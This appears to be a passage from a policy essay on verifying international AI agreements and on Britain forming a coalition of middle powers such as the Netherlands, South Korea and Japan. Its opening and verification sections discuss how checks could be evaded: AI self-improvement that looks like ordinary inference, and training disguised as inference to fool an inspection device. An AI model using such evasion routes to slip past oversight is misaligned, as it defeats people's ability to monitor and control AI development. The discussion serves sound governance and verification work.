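All these methods are better at limiting big training runs than at limiting AI that improves itself, which is what worries Burnham. An AI agent doing research writes code and runs many small experiments, and much of that looks like ordinary inference to an inspector. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to tell apart from inference, because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, as it would for customers. An agreement on self-improvement would probably need people inside the laboratories as well as devices on the cables.

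### What Britain could supply

Verification for international AI agreements is a tiny field. tomsmilton, who runs Amodo in Sheffield, estimates that about 15 engineers work on it full time worldwide and that total spending on it has been less than £15 million. He thinks a £10 million British project would lead the world, though he acknowledges that he would benefit from one. That sum is about 15 per cent of AISI's yearly budget in 2025, so the government could test his claim cheaply.

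Amodo is building a pilot system for verifying inference. tomsmilton suggests that AISI first review this work and attack the system, for example by trying to pass off training as inference. AISI could then set up its own verification team, award research grants and run trials with other governments. The National Cyber Security Centre could look for ways a state might tamper with the equipment. The government's data centres and Isambard-AI could serve as test sites.

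Britain has experience of trying to prove that it is complying with an agreement without giving away secrets. In the late 1980s and in 1990, it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could do this. It later worked with Norway on equipment that could confirm whether an object was a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. The machine that reports only whether a model's answers match would apply the same idea.

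tomsmilton presents verification as a source of leverage comparable to ASML's machines, but the comparison is weak. Both powers would have to trust the equipment, and China would not install a British device without inspecting its design, particularly if British security agencies had helped to test it. The designs would therefore have to be largely public, and American and Chinese companies could then build the equipment themselves. With so few engineers in the field, either government could overtake Britain within a year or two by spending modestly. Britain could hardly threaten to withhold the equipment either, since doing so would wreck an agreement that it wants more than they do.

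The better argument for the spending is that an agreement may fail without working tools, and neither the United States nor China is paying much for them. If British engineers had a tested system ready when the two governments wanted one, the governments might reach an agreement they would otherwise put off or abandon. Such an agreement would change what developers build, even if Britain gained no power over anyone.

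### A coalition of middle powers

Britain could also look for partners that have more to bargain with. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that these countries increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Enikos' headline describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that a smaller group might go ahead if the whole G20 could not agree.

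Seven likely members have quite different things to bring:

| Country | What it could offer or withhold | Main reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI's testing; Arm's new processor designs | Needs American models, chips and intelligence |
| Netherlands | ASML's chipmaking machines and their maintenance | ASML needs American parts and customers |
| Japan | Chemicals and equipment for chip factories | Relies on American forces in Asia |
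| South Korea | Fast memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | Relies on American forces; earns a great deal from memory sales |
| Canada | Electricity, minerals and Cohere's models | Sends most of its exports to the United States |
| France | Mistral's models; nuclear electricity | Wants a European frontier company that rules might hold back |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for ASML's machines | Depends on exports to America and China |

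Together, these countries could seriously damage frontier development. Cutting off South Korean memory would probably have the quickest effect, because advanced AI chips need memory and Micron, the main American supplier, could not soon make up the difference. Refusing to sell new ASML machines would take years to have much effect, though refusing to maintain existing ones would do so sooner.

But the countries that could apply the most pressure have the least reason to do so. SK Hynix earns much of its profit from the rapid growth in AI, so a limit on frontier training could reduce its sales. South Korea and Japan also fear China and North Korea, and would be reluctant to cut off the United States, their main protector. Britain, which has less to withhold, would be asking them to take most of the risk. France wants to reduce Europe's dependence on American models and might prefer helping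 Mistral advance faster to slowing Anthropic down.

Events in June suggest how such a coalition would behave under pressure. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, while the controls were still in force, the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. France had at first opposed the EU joining. Japan and South Korea were already members. Brookings, an American think tank, concludes that middle powers trust Washington less but still side with it by default when they have not built a framework of their own.

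China is recruiting as well. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the agreement to set up its World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. A British-led group would have to compete with both for governments' attention. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a Chatham House paper from February 2026, advises governments to develop "sovereign AI" strategies in line with their national interests. Governments that follow this advice may move in different directions.

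The seven might agree more readily on a common offer to developers than on a threat. Each could accept the results of one shared safety test, with AISI doing much of the work, so that a company would not have to satisfy seven governments separately. Their economies make up a little over a fifth of the world's output outside China, which is similar to the EU's share. A developer with revenue of $12 billion a year, spread in proportion to output, would lose about $2.8 billion a year by leaving all seven, compared with less than $500 million by leaving Britain alone.

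Even so, if the seven countries required a month of tests, the developer could launch late only in those countries, as it would under a British testing law. The group would gain more from a rule requiring the developer to report faults or open its laboratories to inspectors, since the findings would apply to the model wherever the company sold it.

Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI in September, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. None of these countries hosts a leading AI developer, so for now the initiative can put political pressure on the American and Chinese governments but cannot bind the companies.

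To impose requirements on developers, a coalition would need laws in its member countries. The EU and South Korea have laws on general-purpose AI. But Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, so Britain could end up asking its partners to enforce a standard that was not yet compulsory at home.
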